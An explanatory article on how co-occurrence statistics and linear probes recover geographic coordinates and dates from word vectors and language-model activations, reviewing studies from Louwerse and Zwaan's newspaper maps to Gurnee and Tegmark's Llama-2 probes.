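# How word co-occurrence gives text models the layout of places and the order of dates

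## Word counts, word vectors and probes

Names of nearby cities tend to appear in the same passages of text, as do names of people who lived at the same time. A program that only counts how often city names appear together can recover a rough map without being given any coordinates. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) used this method on ordinary newspaper articles to place 50 large American cities roughly where they are.

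In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) recovered coordinates and dates from the internal states of Llama-2, Meta's family of large language models. They took this as evidence that such models hold more than surface statistics. Researchers dispute whether the finding needs an explanation beyond the one that accounts for the newspaper map.

### Counting which words occur together

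Two words co-occur when both appear in the same unit of text, which may be a document, a paragraph or a window of a few words. A co-occurrence table has one row and one column for every word in the vocabulary, and each cell holds the number of times the column word appeared near the row word. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use a window of four words on each side in their computational linguistics textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. In their Wikipedia counts, *pie* appears near *cherry* 442 times and near *digital* 5 times, while *computer* appears near *cherry* twice and near *digital* 1,670 times. A real table has tens of thousands of columns and consists mostly of zeros, because most pairs of words never co-occur.

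Raw counts have an obvious flaw for geography: a big city co-occurs with everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. The measure goes back to information theory, and Church and Hanks (1989), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, brought it to the study of word association. PMI compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

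PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

In an imaginary corpus of 1,000,000 paragraphs, the city of Aldport appears in 2,000 and its smaller neighbour Brayville in 1,000. By chance alone, the two names would appear together in 1,000,000 × 0.002 × 0.001 = 2 paragraphs. They share 16, eight times as many, so their PMI is log₂ 8 = 3. Corvick, a metropolis at the far end of the country, appears in 10,000 paragraphs and shares 20 of them with Aldport. That is more than Brayville shares, but we would expect 20 by chance for a name that common, so Corvick's PMI with Aldport is log₂ 1 = 0.

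One weakness of PMI, described in the textbook chapter *Vector Semantics and Embeddings*, is that very rare words tend to get very high values. If a hamlet's name appears in only one paragraph of the invented corpus and happens to be beside Aldport there, the two names get a PMI of about 9. Negative values are unreliable too. Two words that each have a probability of one in a million should appear together by chance with a probability of one in a trillion, and only an enormous corpus could show that they appear together less often than that. Many researchers therefore replace every negative value with zero and call the result positive PMI.

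Aldport and Brayville appear in the same paragraphs, which is first-order co-occurrence. Two words have higher-order co-occurrence when they appear near similar words, whether or not they also appear near each other. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of *wrote*, which is a first-order associate of *book* and *poem* but a higher-order associate of *said* and *remarked*, because similar words surround all three verbs.

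The distinction matters in practice for city names. Louwerse and Zwaan expected Memphis to co-occur with Nashville more than with Chicago, but in a corpus of modest size Memphis and Nashville may never share a paragraph. A first-order count would then show no association between them. Both would still occur near *Tennessee*, for example, and near other words that themselves occur near *Tennessee*, so a method that follows these indirect links can work with far less text.

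The width of the window also affects the kind of similarity the counts capture. Jurafsky and Martin report an experiment by Levy and Goldberg in which, with a window of two words on each side, the nearest neighbours of *Hogwarts*, the school in the Harry Potter novels, were other fictional schools. With five words on each side, they were *Dumbledore* and *Malfoy*, characters from the same novels. Narrow windows presumably group city names with other city names, and wider ones group them with the people, rivers and football clubs of their own region.

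### From tables to static word vectors

Each row of a co-occurrence table is a vector, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. The usual measure of similarity between two of these vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they have no nonzero counts in common. Using counts for just three context words (*pie*, *data* and *computer*), Jurafsky and Martin get a cosine of 0.996 between *digital* and *information* and 0.018 between *cherry* and *information*.

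These rows are unwieldy, and they miss some similarities. If one word often occurs near *car* and another often occurs near *automobile*, those counts go in separate columns, as if the two contexts were unrelated. Several methods compress the same information into a few hundred numbers per word.

The newspaper map comes from latent semantic analysis (LSA). LSA starts with a table of how often each word occurs in each paragraph. For the *New York Times* sample that Louwerse and Zwaan used, the table covered 53,263 words and 35,299 paragraphs. LSA damps each count with a logarithm and gives less weight to words that are spread evenly across paragraphs. Singular value decomposition then factors the table A into three matrices, A = UΣVᵀ. The numbers on the diagonal of Σ rank the directions in which the table varies, from most to least important. LSA keeps only the top 300 or so directions.

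The vectors have only 300 dimensions for 53,263 words, so words with similar patterns of use end up sharing dimensions. Two cities can therefore have a high cosine similarity even if no paragraph mentions both.

Word2vec, a software package from 2013, never builds the table. Its best-known algorithm, skip-gram with negative sampling, turns running text into a guessing task: is this word likely to appear near that one? Every word begins with two random vectors, one for its role as the target word and one for its role as context. The program estimates the probability that context word c really occurs near target word w from the dot product of their vectors (multiply them number by number, then add up):

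P(c occurs near w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c·w))

When the text contains "apricot jam", the program nudges the vectors of *apricot* and *jam* to raise their dot product. It also draws a few random words, perhaps *matrix* and *Tolstoy*, and lowers their dot products with *apricot*. After many such passes, people keep the vectors and no longer need the guesses.

GloVe, published a year later, uses counts from the whole corpus and fits its vectors to ratios of co-occurrence probabilities. FastText extends word2vec by giving vectors to short runs of letters inside each word, so it can handle words that were not in its training text. Its word vectors therefore reflect spelling as well as neighboring words. This matters for place names, since an ending such as *-ville* or *-burg* may be a clue to the region on its own.

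In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) note that LSA, word2vec and GloVe all learn only from how often pairs of words co-occur. They also draw on an earlier result by Karkada and others that the vectors such word-embedding models learn are the leading components of a table that approximates the table of PMI values. These vectors are a useful test case because if a regression finds latitude in them, that information must have come from pairwise co-occurrence.

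The vectors are static, meaning each word gets one list of numbers that averages over all its uses. *Paris* therefore has the same vector in a sentence about the Louvre as in one about Paris, Texas. The vectors are also a little unstable, because word2vec starts from random numbers and samples its contrast words at random. Two runs on the same corpus can give different vectors, so Jurafsky and Martin recommend averaging over several runs. Small differences in score between sets of static vectors probably matter little.

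### What a language model computes instead

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It also starts with a fixed vector for every token, but that vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer rewrites it using the vectors of earlier tokens. The resulting numbers are the model's activations at that token and layer. The model computes them anew for each text, so *Paris* after "the sheriff drove back to" can have different activations from *Paris* after "the Louvre is in".

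Gurnee and Tegmark collected activations for a place by running its name through Llama-2, sometimes after a short prompt, and saving the numbers at the last token of the name for each layer. Each layer gives between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, depending on the size of the model, compared with about 300 in a typical static vector.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, found that Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model, splits 97 per cent of the names he tested into more than one token, with a median of three. The starting vector of the last token therefore belongs to only a fragment of the name. Even when a name appears on its own, later layers have to combine the fragments before the activations can carry anything specific to the place or person named.

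### Linear probes, held-out tests and R²

A linear probe is a regression that predicts a property of an item, such as the latitude of a city, from the item's vector. The method does not depend on where the vector came from, so the same probe works on static vectors and on activations, which allows a direct comparison between the two.

Put the vectors of n places into a matrix A, with one row per place, and their true latitudes and longitudes into a matrix Y with two columns. The probe is a matrix of weights W that should make AW as close to Y as possible. With thousands of numbers per place, an ordinary regression could fit accidents of the particular places it saw. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore use ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights. It chooses the W that minimises

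‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

and this problem has an exact solution, Ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY, where I is the identity matrix. The first term is the squared error, and λ sets how heavily large weights count against the fit. They choose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation within the training data: fit on all the training places but one, predict the missing one, and prefer the λ that does best over all such trials.

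A probe is best judged on places that were not used to fit it. Researchers set aside part of the data, fit the weights on the rest and then predict the held-out part. This test is fairly easy when the split is random, because the training data will usually include places near a held-out town and others in the same country. It is much harder when a whole continent is withheld.

The usual measure of success is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for:

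R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the true values from their mean)

If four held-out cities are at latitudes 30, 35, 40 and 45 and a probe predicts 33, 34, 41 and 42, the squared errors add up to 20. The squared distances of the true latitudes from their mean add up to 125, so R² is 1 − 20/125 = 0.84. A probe that predicted the mean latitude of 37.5 for every city would score 0.

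The same errors give a much lower R² when the cities are closer together. If the four cities lay at 36, 37, 38 and 39 degrees, the squared distances from the mean would add up to only 5. Errors of 3, 1, 1 and 3 degrees would then give an R² of −3, far worse than guessing the mean each time. R² can therefore be high over the whole world even when the towns within any one country are poorly ordered.

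A probe learns from labelled examples how to turn a vector into degrees or years, so part of any map it produces comes from the labels. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that good predictions on held-out items show that the information is linearly decodable, but not that the model uses it.

### Two readings of a decoded map

The distributional account holds that the places and dates a probe decodes from a text model reflect which words occur together. It builds on the idea, proposed in the 1950s by linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, that words in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. Barenholtz applies this idea to probes. Places in one region tend to share vocabulary about language, culture and weather, and writers tend to describe historical figures in the vocabulary of their eras. A network that learns to predict words from other words will therefore tend to give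 similar activations to nearby places and to people of the same era. The probe can turn that similarity into coordinates or years, even if the model has built nothing one would call a map.

The rival reading is that language models build a representation of the world that goes beyond word associations. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that a model, in compressing its training data, may learn a compact and coherent account of the process that produced the text, which would include the positions of places. They say their evidence favours this view over the view that models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics". They describe representations of space and time as basic ingredients of a world model, but accept that these do not amount to a dynamic, causal model of the world.

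On both readings, probes can decode the coordinates, and the model got them from text. If co-occurrence falls off regularly with distance, then a full enough record of co-occurrence already contains much of a map, and "mere statistics" is a poor name for it. The two readings still differ on whether the layers of a language model add something of a different kind or a richer and better-sorted version of the same associations.

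Barenholtz says that decoding accuracy cannot settle this by itself, and that his results do not show that language models lack internal models of the world. He proposes tests in which word patterns differ from the facts, such as a town that is not where its name and the words that usually appear near it would suggest.

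## Maps drawn from word similarities alone

Louwerse and Zwaan summarized their hypothesis as "cities that are located together are debated together". They suggested that speakers know roughly where places are and that this knowledge affects which names they use together. Geography would then get into text even when nobody is writing about it. *Grounding the Ungrounded* (Recchia and Louwerse, 2014) compares the idea to Waldo Tobler's first law of geography, proposed in 1970, which holds that all things are related to some degree, and more strongly the closer together they are. Neighbouring cities share rivers, employers, storms and sports rivalries, and newspapers report on all of these.

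The law does not specify how fast relatedness falls with distance, but this may not matter much for a rough map. If nearer cities usually have more similar vectors, the ranking of the similarities alone rules out most layouts.

### Fifty cities in three newspapers

Louwerse and Zwaan meant to use the 50 largest American cities, but mistakenly included Colorado Springs, Mesa and Louisville instead of San Juan, Pittsburgh and Toledo. The text came from random samples of three newspapers from 1994 to 1996: 3.0 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, 4.9 million of the *New York Times* and 3.9 million of the *Los Angeles Times*. They dropped paragraphs of fewer than 100 words, which give LSA too little context, and built a separate 300-dimensional LSA space for each newspaper. In each space they computed the cosine between each of the 1,225 pairs of cities and arranged the results in a 50-by-50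 table.

These cosines are noisy. None of the 50 nearest neighbours of *Seattle* in the LSA space was also among the nearest neighbours of *Portland*. *New York* had a cosine of 0.88 with *New Orleans* but also 0.46 with *new car*, presumably because of the shared word *new*. *Washington* could mean the state or the capital. Some cities appeared too rarely for their vectors to carry much information about location. The *New York Times* sample mentioned New York 4,586 times and Virginia Beach twice. The number of mentions did correlate with population, at 0.85 in the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.84 in the *New York Times* and 0.61 in the *Los Angeles Times*.

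### How multidimensional scaling makes a map

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) looks for positions on a plane whose distances match a table of dissimilarities. Suppose four invented towns have these dissimilarities:

| | Aldport | Brayville | Corvick | Dunmere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldport | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Brayville | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Corvick | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Dunmere | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

We can put Aldport at (0, 0) and Brayville at (3, 0). Corvick has to be 4 units from Aldport and 5 from Brayville, so it must go at (0, 4) or (0, −4). If we choose (0, 4), Dunmere has to go at (3, 4), and the map is a rectangle. If we choose (0, −4), Dunmere has to go at (3, −4), and we get the mirror image, which fits the table equally well.

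Real tables never fit this neatly. If the dissimilarity between Corvick and Dunmere were 4 instead of 3, no arrangement of the towns on a plane would match all six numbers. An MDS program then starts from some arrangement and keeps moving the points until the misfit stops shrinking. A common measure of the misfit is stress:

stress = √[ Σ(map distance − dissimilarity)² / Σ(map distance)² ]

For the rectangle, the single error of 1 gives a numerator of 1, and the six squared distances add up to 100, so the stress is √(1/100) = 0.1. Slight adjustments could lower it further.

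Louwerse and Zwaan converted the cosines, which measure similarity, into dissimilarities by taking straight-line distances between the cities' columns of cosines. Two cities therefore counted as close when they had similar cosines with the other cities. MDS then placed the 50 cities on a plane. Stress was between 0.32 and 0.35, and the distances on the maps accounted for 62 per cent of the variance in the *Wall Street Journal* dissimilarities, and for 51 and 52 per cent in the other two newspapers. Much of what distinguishes the cities in these papers therefore does not fit on any flat map, as one would expect, since newspapers also mention cities in connection with banking, film studios or army bases.

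### Why the map has no north

Placing Brayville to the right of Aldport in the example was arbitrary. It could have gone in any direction, with the other towns rotated to match. Shifting, rotating or reflecting a map changes none of its distances, so a table of dissimilarities fits all of these versions equally well. The table doesn't determine the scale either, because cosines are not in kilometres. *Reconstructing Maps from Text* (Avery, Goldstone and Jones, 2020) lists the same freedoms for its version of MDS, which tries to match only the rank order of the dissimilarities.

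Louwerse and Zwaan accept that their method cannot distinguish the real layout from one with north and south, or east and west, reversed. Only a comparison with an atlas can settle which is right. Bidimensional regression, the technique behind the bidimensional correlation, finds the shift, rotation and scale that best fit one map to the other, and then measures how well the points agree. The map's position, size and orientation therefore come from the real coordinates, and only its shape comes from the newspapers.

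A table of word similarities contains at most the relative positions of the cities, without showing which direction is north, so claims that text alone "contains" latitude need qualifying. A linear probe can recover latitude because its training labels supply that direction.

### What the newspaper maps got right

In all three newspapers, the first dimension of the MDS map correlated with longitude and the second with latitude. Louwerse and Zwaan report these correlations:

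| Text | Longitude | Latitude | Bidimensional |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| *New York Times* | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Short word sequences from the web | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

All of these correlations are statistically significant, but none of the maps is accurate. Squaring a bidimensional correlation gives the share of the variance in the true positions that the fitted map accounts for, which is 28 per cent for the *Wall Street Journal* and only 8 per cent for the *New York Times*.

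Cities mentioned more often tended to be placed more accurately. In the *New York Times*, the bidimensional correlation was 0.24 for the 33 least-mentioned cities and 0.59 for the seven most-mentioned. In the *Los Angeles Times*, it was highest for the group with a middling number of mentions. These comparisons deserve little weight, because a fit that can adjust shift, rotation and scale will match a handful of points fairly well wherever they lie.

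The maps drawn from newspapers were also less accurate for cities near each paper's home. Errors for western cities were largest with the *Los Angeles Times*, while errors for the Northeast and Midwest were larger with the two New York papers than with the *Times* of Los Angeles. Earlier experiments had found a similar bias in people's estimates, which gave Louwerse and Zwaan a reason to look for it. One possible cause is that a paper mentions nearby cities in connection with so many local matters that these mentions obscure the distances between them.

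They also checked whether any one of the 300 LSA dimensions captured longitude or latitude by itself. The best correlation was 0.49, between longitude and dimension 104 of the *Wall Street Journal* space, and the best dimensions differed between newspapers. With 300 dimensions and only 50 cities, chance would produce a best correlation of around 0.4, so there is little sign of a dedicated longitude dimension, and any geographical signal seems to be spread over many dimensions. Principal component analysis, another way of reducing the table of cosines to two dimensions, gave about the same correlations as MDS.

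### Ruling out datelines

Newspaper stories often open with the city they come from, followed by the state. This convention could produce such maps, since Memphis and Nashville might be similar just because both names come before *Tennessee* at the top of articles. That similarity would still come from co-occurrence, but it would be weak support for the idea that writers discuss nearby cities together.

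Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the study with first-order counts from a very different source, a Google collection of word sequences from about a trillion words of web text. They counted how often each pair of the 50 city names appeared in the same sequence of four or five words and applied MDS to the raw counts. The resulting map had a bidimensional correlation of 0.32, within the range of the newspaper maps, although its distances accounted for only 23 per cent of the variance in the dissimilarities.

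The result makes it unlikely that newspaper format or LSA alone produced the maps. It also shows how much LSA gains from indirect links, because first-order counts from a web collection about 250,000 times larger than the newspaper samples did no better. The comparison is somewhat unfair to first-order counts, however, because raw counts favour big cities, which PMI would have corrected, and the five-word window excluded names that were farther apart.

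### Chinese and Arabic text

The newspaper maps all come from one language and one country. In *The Chinese Route Argument* (2012), Louwerse, Hutchinson and Cai applied the same procedure to cities in China and the Middle East, using Chinese and Arabic text.

The Chinese text came from 165 books, mostly on history, philosophy and economics, with some fiction. None of it was news, so datelines could not have helped. The researchers chose the 50 largest Chinese cities but dropped two whose cosines could not be computed. For the remaining 48, the first MDS dimension correlated with latitude at 0.64 and the second with longitude at 0.33. The bidimensional correlation was 0.57, slightly higher than for the best American newspaper.

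The Arabic text was mostly history and fiction. For 50 Middle Eastern cities, the correlations were 0.41 with latitude and 0.57 with longitude, and the bidimensional correlation was 0.53.

Louwerse and colleagues also calculated the correlation expected by chance, which the American study had not done. For each region, they randomly paired the estimated positions with the wrong cities 1,000 times and refitted the map each time. The bidimensional correlation averaged 0.13 in both regions, with a standard deviation of 0.06 for China and 0.07 for the Middle East. The correlations for the actual Chinese and Arabic maps are far higher. If chance correlations are similar for the American cities, the *New York Times* map's correlation of 0.28 is only a little over two standard deviations above the chance average.

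Louwerse and colleagues think it very unlikely that the results came from the books stating where the cities are, since the texts covered so many subjects and LSA is hardly sensitive to explicit directions. LSA ignores word order, so it would treat "Beijing is north of Shanghai" and "Shanghai is north of Beijing" as the same sentence. Mentioning the two cities together could still raise their similarity, but LSA would not capture which one is north of the other.

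### The Chinese route argument

The study's title plays on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese produces answers in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols. The answers may be correct, but the person understands none of them. Cognitive scientists often cite the argument to show that words get their meaning from perception and action, not from other words alone.

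Louwerse and colleagues imagine an English speaker alone with Chinese newspapers. From the way city names appear together, this reader could work out which cities are close to each other without understanding the text. They accept that the reader would have to know that the words are city names and where at least one of the cities is. If the reader knew the location of Ürümqi, in the far west, for example, they argue that the reader could work out where the other cities go on a map of China.

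One known city is not enough, though, because the map can still rotate around it, change size or flip over. A second city would fix the rotation and scale, and a third, not in line with the other two, would settle the reflection. An outline of the country might also help, since a badly rotated map would put cities in the sea. The argument needs more grounding than was suggested, but still only a little, since a few known cities would give approximate positions for dozens of others.

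### Middle-earth

Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, applied the method to the fictional Middle-earth. They found that co-occurrences of city names in the text of J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Hobbit* predicted the cities' longitude and latitude. They also compared the result with estimates by people who had read the books or memorised a map.

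The Middle-earth novels are a tiny corpus, with no trade flows or football leagues to make neighbouring cities appear together. Their geography comes from one author, who planned his story with maps. The long journeys in the books probably help, because characters who travel on foot reach places in geographical order, so neighbouring places tend to fall in the same chapters. Newspapers have no such plot, so the Middle-earth result is weak evidence of how well the method should work on ordinary text. It does show that the method can work on invented places if the text is written around a consistent geography.

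### How much better the maps can get

The newspaper maps might be poor because the text contains little geographic information or because the method recovers little of it. Recchia and Louwerse tested the second possibility using the same three newspapers and 50 cities. They kept only documents that mentioned at least one of the cities and varied the settings of LSA one at a time.

Leaving out short documents helped most. Removing those more than 1.8 median deviations below the median length raised the average bidimensional correlation across the three newspapers to its peak of 0.66. Setting a maximum length made no consistent difference. Short documents may add mostly noise because they have less room for the shared surrounding words that make two cities similar.

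Results also depended on the number of dimensions, and were best at 200 and worse by 300, the customary number, which the original study used. An LSA space with only two dimensions did very badly, even though the final map has only two. The method needs enough dimensions to separate the many subjects newspapers cover before MDS can reduce the similarities between cities to two dimensions. Recchia and Louwerse got respectable maps from as few as 20,000 documents.

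They conclude that language contains more geographic information than the original study suggested, with correlations above 0.6 for all three newspapers. This is probably right, but 0.66 is optimistic because they chose the best settings by checking the maps against the true positions of the same 50 cities, and held out no cities for a final test. Other minimum lengths gave averages as low as 0.24, and someone without the true positions would not know which setting to trust.

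Some of the improvement could also come from how they compared the maps with the atlas. They used an affine fit, which can stretch and skew a map as well as shift, rotate and scale it. This extra freedom can only raise the correlation. Louwerse and Zwaan do not specify which kind of fit they used, so theirs may have been more restricted.

Even a correlation of 0.66 accounts for only 44 per cent of the variance in the cities' positions. In one test by Avery and colleagues, on invented cities that formed two clusters, a map made with GloVe had a bidimensional correlation of 0.77. They still call it only a rough approximation, because it did not separate the two clusters well.

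### Regions or distances?

A more serious objection is that these maps may show which region a city belongs to but very little about distances. Text about a state mentions cities in that state, so LSA could group cities by state without learning that El Paso is closer to Arizona than Houston is. If the groups are in roughly the right places, the map will still correlate with the real one.

A map can correlate highly with the true one even if it places cities only by region. Moving each of the 50 American cities to the average position of its Census region (West, Midwest, Northeast or South) produces a map with only four points, where every distance within a region is zero. Its bidimensional correlation with the true map is about 0.84, higher than that of any of the LSA maps. A correlation of 0.5 or 0.6 therefore cannot show that a method has recovered distances.

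The Middle Eastern map looks similar. Louwerse and colleagues print every city's position, and the cities cluster by country. (Their text lists Egypt and Yemen and excludes Saudi Arabia, but their table has no Egyptian or Yemeni cities and includes nine Saudi ones, as well as 19 from Iran.) On the second dimension, which correlates with longitude, 18 of the 19 Iranian cities are above 0.78 and all 31 cities outside Iran are below zero. On the first dimension, all 12 Iraqi cities are positive and all the Saudi and Syrian ones are negative.

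Within these groups, a city's position on the map seems to have little to do with distance. Aleppo, in northern Syria, and Dammam, on the Saudi coast of the Persian Gulf, are more than 1,600 kilometres apart but almost coincide on the map. Ardabil and Kerman, at opposite ends of Iran, also almost coincide. The second dimension correlates with longitude at 0.57 across all 50 cities, but at −0.06 for the 19 Iranian cities alone, based on the positions in the table. The first dimension correlates with the Iranian cities' latitudes at −0.08. Most of this map's success comes from putting Iran east of Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia.

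The map of Chinese cities is also uneven, even though no national borders separate them. Shenyang, Changchun, Harbin and other northeastern cities are correctly grouped at one edge. But Guangzhou and Kowloon, a part of Hong Kong about 130 kilometres away, are at nearly opposite ends of the second dimension. Kowloon's Chinese name also means "nine dragons", which may have affected its position because the collection included classic fiction.

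The clustering could partly be a product of MDS. Its two dimensions mainly capture the largest differences in the table, and in Arabic books an Iranian city probably differs much more from a Saudi city than from another Iranian one. The order of cities within Iran might still be present in the 300 LSA dimensions but be too weak to affect the map. A method that is given the locations of some cities could search those dimensions for it, but MDS can't because it uses only the similarities between words.

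## Coordinates predicted when some locations are known

MDS has to position every city at once from similarities alone. The task is much easier when the true locations of some places are known. Recchia and Louwerse give the example of a reader who knows where San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley are and reads a passage that mentions them along with Hayward, an unfamiliar name. The reader can guess that Hayward is somewhere near San Francisco Bay.

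Known places set the map's orientation and scale, which similarities alone don't determine. Predicting an unknown place then requires only enough text to show which known places it resembles. Keeping the known places fixed also limits how far errors spread. To map 50 cities, MDS has to estimate 100 coordinates, two for each city, and one badly placed city can push others out of position. If 49 of the cities stay fixed, it has to estimate only two coordinates, using the remaining city's similarities to the other 49.

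### One unknown city among 49

In their second study, Recchia and Louwerse used the same newspapers and 50 cities as in their first, but treated each city in turn as the only one whose location was unknown. The table of dissimilarities held the true distances between the other 49, and only the row and column for the unknown city came from text. Each of these entries was 1 minus the LSA cosine, rescaled so that the row had the same mean and spread as a typical row of true distances. They then used a version of MDS that can hold points fixed to find the position that best matched the row.

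With the best settings, the bidimensional correlation averaged 0.68 across the three newspapers, barely above the 0.66 that Recchia and Louwerse got without known cities. What improved was how little the result depended on the settings:

| Setting varied | No known cities | 49 known cities |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum document length | 0.24 to 0.66 | 0.63 to 0.68 |
| Corpus size (20,000 to 100,000 documents) | 0.46 to 0.61 | 0.63 to 0.65 |
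| Number of LSA dimensions (50 or more) | 0.49 to 0.66 | 0.58 to 0.68 |

Once the locations of 49 cities are fixed, almost any setting works about as well as the best one. The choice of settings is therefore much less of a concern than for the unanchored maps, whose best settings could be found only by comparing the maps with an atlas.

The rescaling may be one reason the correlation did not rise further. It gives every unknown city the same average distance from the others, but Seattle, in a corner of the country, is much farther from most cities than a Midwestern city is. Cities near the edge probably end up too close to the middle.

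### Averaging the most associated cities

For their third study, Recchia and Louwerse dropped both LSA and MDS and gave the program far more known places. They started with all American cities and towns of at least 20,000 people. They then removed any that shared a name with another and any whose name was also a word in the official Scrabble dictionary, such as Mobile, Alabama. This left 1,283 known places. The unknown places were the same 50 cities as before.

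They used Google's collection of short word sequences from the web, counted how often a known and an unknown city appeared in the same sequence of four or five words, and converted the counts into PMI. For each unknown city, they took the k known places with the highest PMI and found the city closest to that group. They discarded any of these places more than 600 miles (about 970 kilometres) from this central city and averaged the latitudes and longitudes of the rest.

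Suppose Ostley is an invented town of unknown location, k is 4, and these known cities have the highest PMI with it:

| Known city | Latitude | Longitude | PMI with Ostley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldport | 40.0° N | 90.0° W | 6.1 |
| Brayville | 41.0° N | 89.0° W | 5.4 |
| Dunmere | 39.6° N | 91.3° W | 4.8 |
| Corvick | 34.0° N | 118.0° W | 4.5 |

The program discards Corvick because it is about 2,600 kilometres from Aldport, the central city. Perhaps Corvick has a suburb that is also called Ostley. The estimate is the average of the other three cities' coordinates: (40.0 + 41.0 + 39.6) / 3 = 40.2° N and (90.0 + 89.0 + 91.3) / 3 = 90.1° W. Including Corvick would have moved the estimate more than 600 kilometres, to 38.7° N, 97.1° W. PMI is used only to choose which cities enter the average, so a city with a PMI of 6.1 has the same weight as one with a PMI of 4.8.

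Recchia and Louwerse tried every k from 1 to 20. The bidimensional correlation ranged from 0.78 to 0.91, and the average distance between estimated and true positions was smallest at k = 10. These correlations are much higher than the 0.32 that Louwerse and Zwaan got by applying MDS to raw counts from similar web sequences. Part of the improvement must come from using PMI instead of raw counts and part from the 1,283 known places, but the study was not designed to separate the two effects. Recchia and Louwerse do not claim that the method beats LSA, because they used much more text and many more known locations than in their second study. They present the result as proof that place names alone can locate a city accurately if enough other locations are available.

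The correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it seems, for two reasons. The crude map that puts every city at the centre of its Census region already reaches about 0.84, which is within the range for this method. The correlation is also calculated after a further fit to the true map, even though the estimates are already in degrees. That fit hides any general pull towards the middle of the country, which averaging neighbours tends to produce. For example, nearly all the American cities around San Diego lie to its north or east, so their average does too.

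### A linear probe does much the same

The linear probe looks like a different kind of method, because it learns weights for the numbers in a vector and never mentions neighbours. But its predictions are also combinations of known coordinates. If A again holds the vectors of the known places and Y their coordinates, the ridge solution Ŵ gives a new place with vector x (written as a row) the prediction

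xŴ = x(AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY = xAᵀ(AAᵀ + λI)⁻¹Y

The expression to the left of Y is a list of weights, one for each known place, so the prediction is a weighted sum of the known coordinates. The first factor, xAᵀ, contains the dot products between the new vector and each known vector, which measure their similarity. The second factor, (AAᵀ + λI)⁻¹, adjusts for similarities among the known places, so that 50 nearly identical Californian vectors do not count 50 times over.

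In a small example, two known towns have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and lie 10 degrees north and 5 degrees south of the average latitude. A new town has the vector (0.8, 0.2), so its dot products with them are 0.8 and 0.2. Because the dot product of the two known vectors is zero, the adjustment with λ = 0.25 divides the new town's dot products by 1.25, which gives weights of 0.64 and 0.16. The predicted latitude is 0.64 × 10 + 0.16 × (−5) = 5.6 degrees north of average. Without the penalty it would be 7, so the penalty moves predictions towards the mean.

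A probe uses all the known places, whereas Recchia and Louwerse used at most 20. Its weights can be negative and need not add up to 1, so it can put a town outside the area the known places cover. In both methods, though, the vectors supply only similarities, and the latitudes come entirely from Y, the coordinates of the known places.

### What word vectors predict about countries and cities

Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, tested whether regression can find hundreds of facts besides latitude in word vectors. They used word2vec vectors, built from about 100 billion words of news, for 260 countries and 1,645 cities. Each vector had 1,000 numbers. The facts came from Freebase, a public database, and included 707 numeric and 247 yes-or-no attributes for countries alone.

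They split the data by place, using 60 per cent of the places for training, 20 per cent for choosing settings and 20 per cent for the final test, so the model never saw any attribute of a test country. They fitted a separate logistic regression to each attribute. A logistic regression is a linear probe whose output passes through an S-shaped curve that keeps it between 0 and 1. They rescaled the numeric attributes to the same range.

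To score predictions of a numeric attribute, Gupta and colleagues listed the countries in order of their true values and counted how many places each predicted value fell from its correct position. The score is the median of this error divided by the length of the list, so 0 is perfect. Averaged over all the numeric attributes of countries, predictions from the vectors scored 0.22, compared with 0.35 for always guessing the mean. Even when its input was the Freebase attributes themselves, which included the values it had to predict, the same model scored 0.14. For cities, the scores were 0.25 with the vectors, 0.35 for guessing the mean and 0.21 with the Freebase attributes.

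The averages conceal large differences between attributes of countries:

| Attribute | Word vectors | Guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| GDP per person | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Fertility rate | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Telephone calling code | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Total GDP | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Population | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Numeric ISO country code | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Government debt as a share of GDP | 0.33 | 0.19 |
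| Date founded | 0.46 | 0.41 |

The model predicted location more accurately than any other numeric attribute. Its score of 0.07 means that a typical prediction was about 17 places off in a list of 250. The yes-or-no attributes show the same pattern. The model was right 98 per cent of the time about which continent a country is on, compared with 84 per cent for always giving the more common answer. For forms of government, the figures were 84 and 81 per cent.

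Gupta and colleagues explain the differences mainly by whether an attribute affects how people write about a country. Luxembourg appears near words like *rich* and *broadband* more often than India does, which helps predict GDP per person. Total GDP depends heavily on a country's size, which affects the surrounding words less. Scarce data explains some of the failures, since Freebase had debt figures for only about 24 countries and founding dates for about 61.

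The model predicted countries' calling codes as well as it predicted fertility, though hardly anyone writes about a country in a way that depends on its calling code. It could do this because calling codes vary by region. Codes beginning with 2 are mostly African, those beginning with 3 belong to southern and eastern Europe, and those beginning with 4 to western and northern Europe. Numeric ISO country codes follow roughly alphabetical order, and on those the model did worse than guessing the mean. A regression can therefore predict a number that the vectors do not encode, provided that number varies with something they do encode. The same could be true of latitude, which varies with climate, language and wealth.

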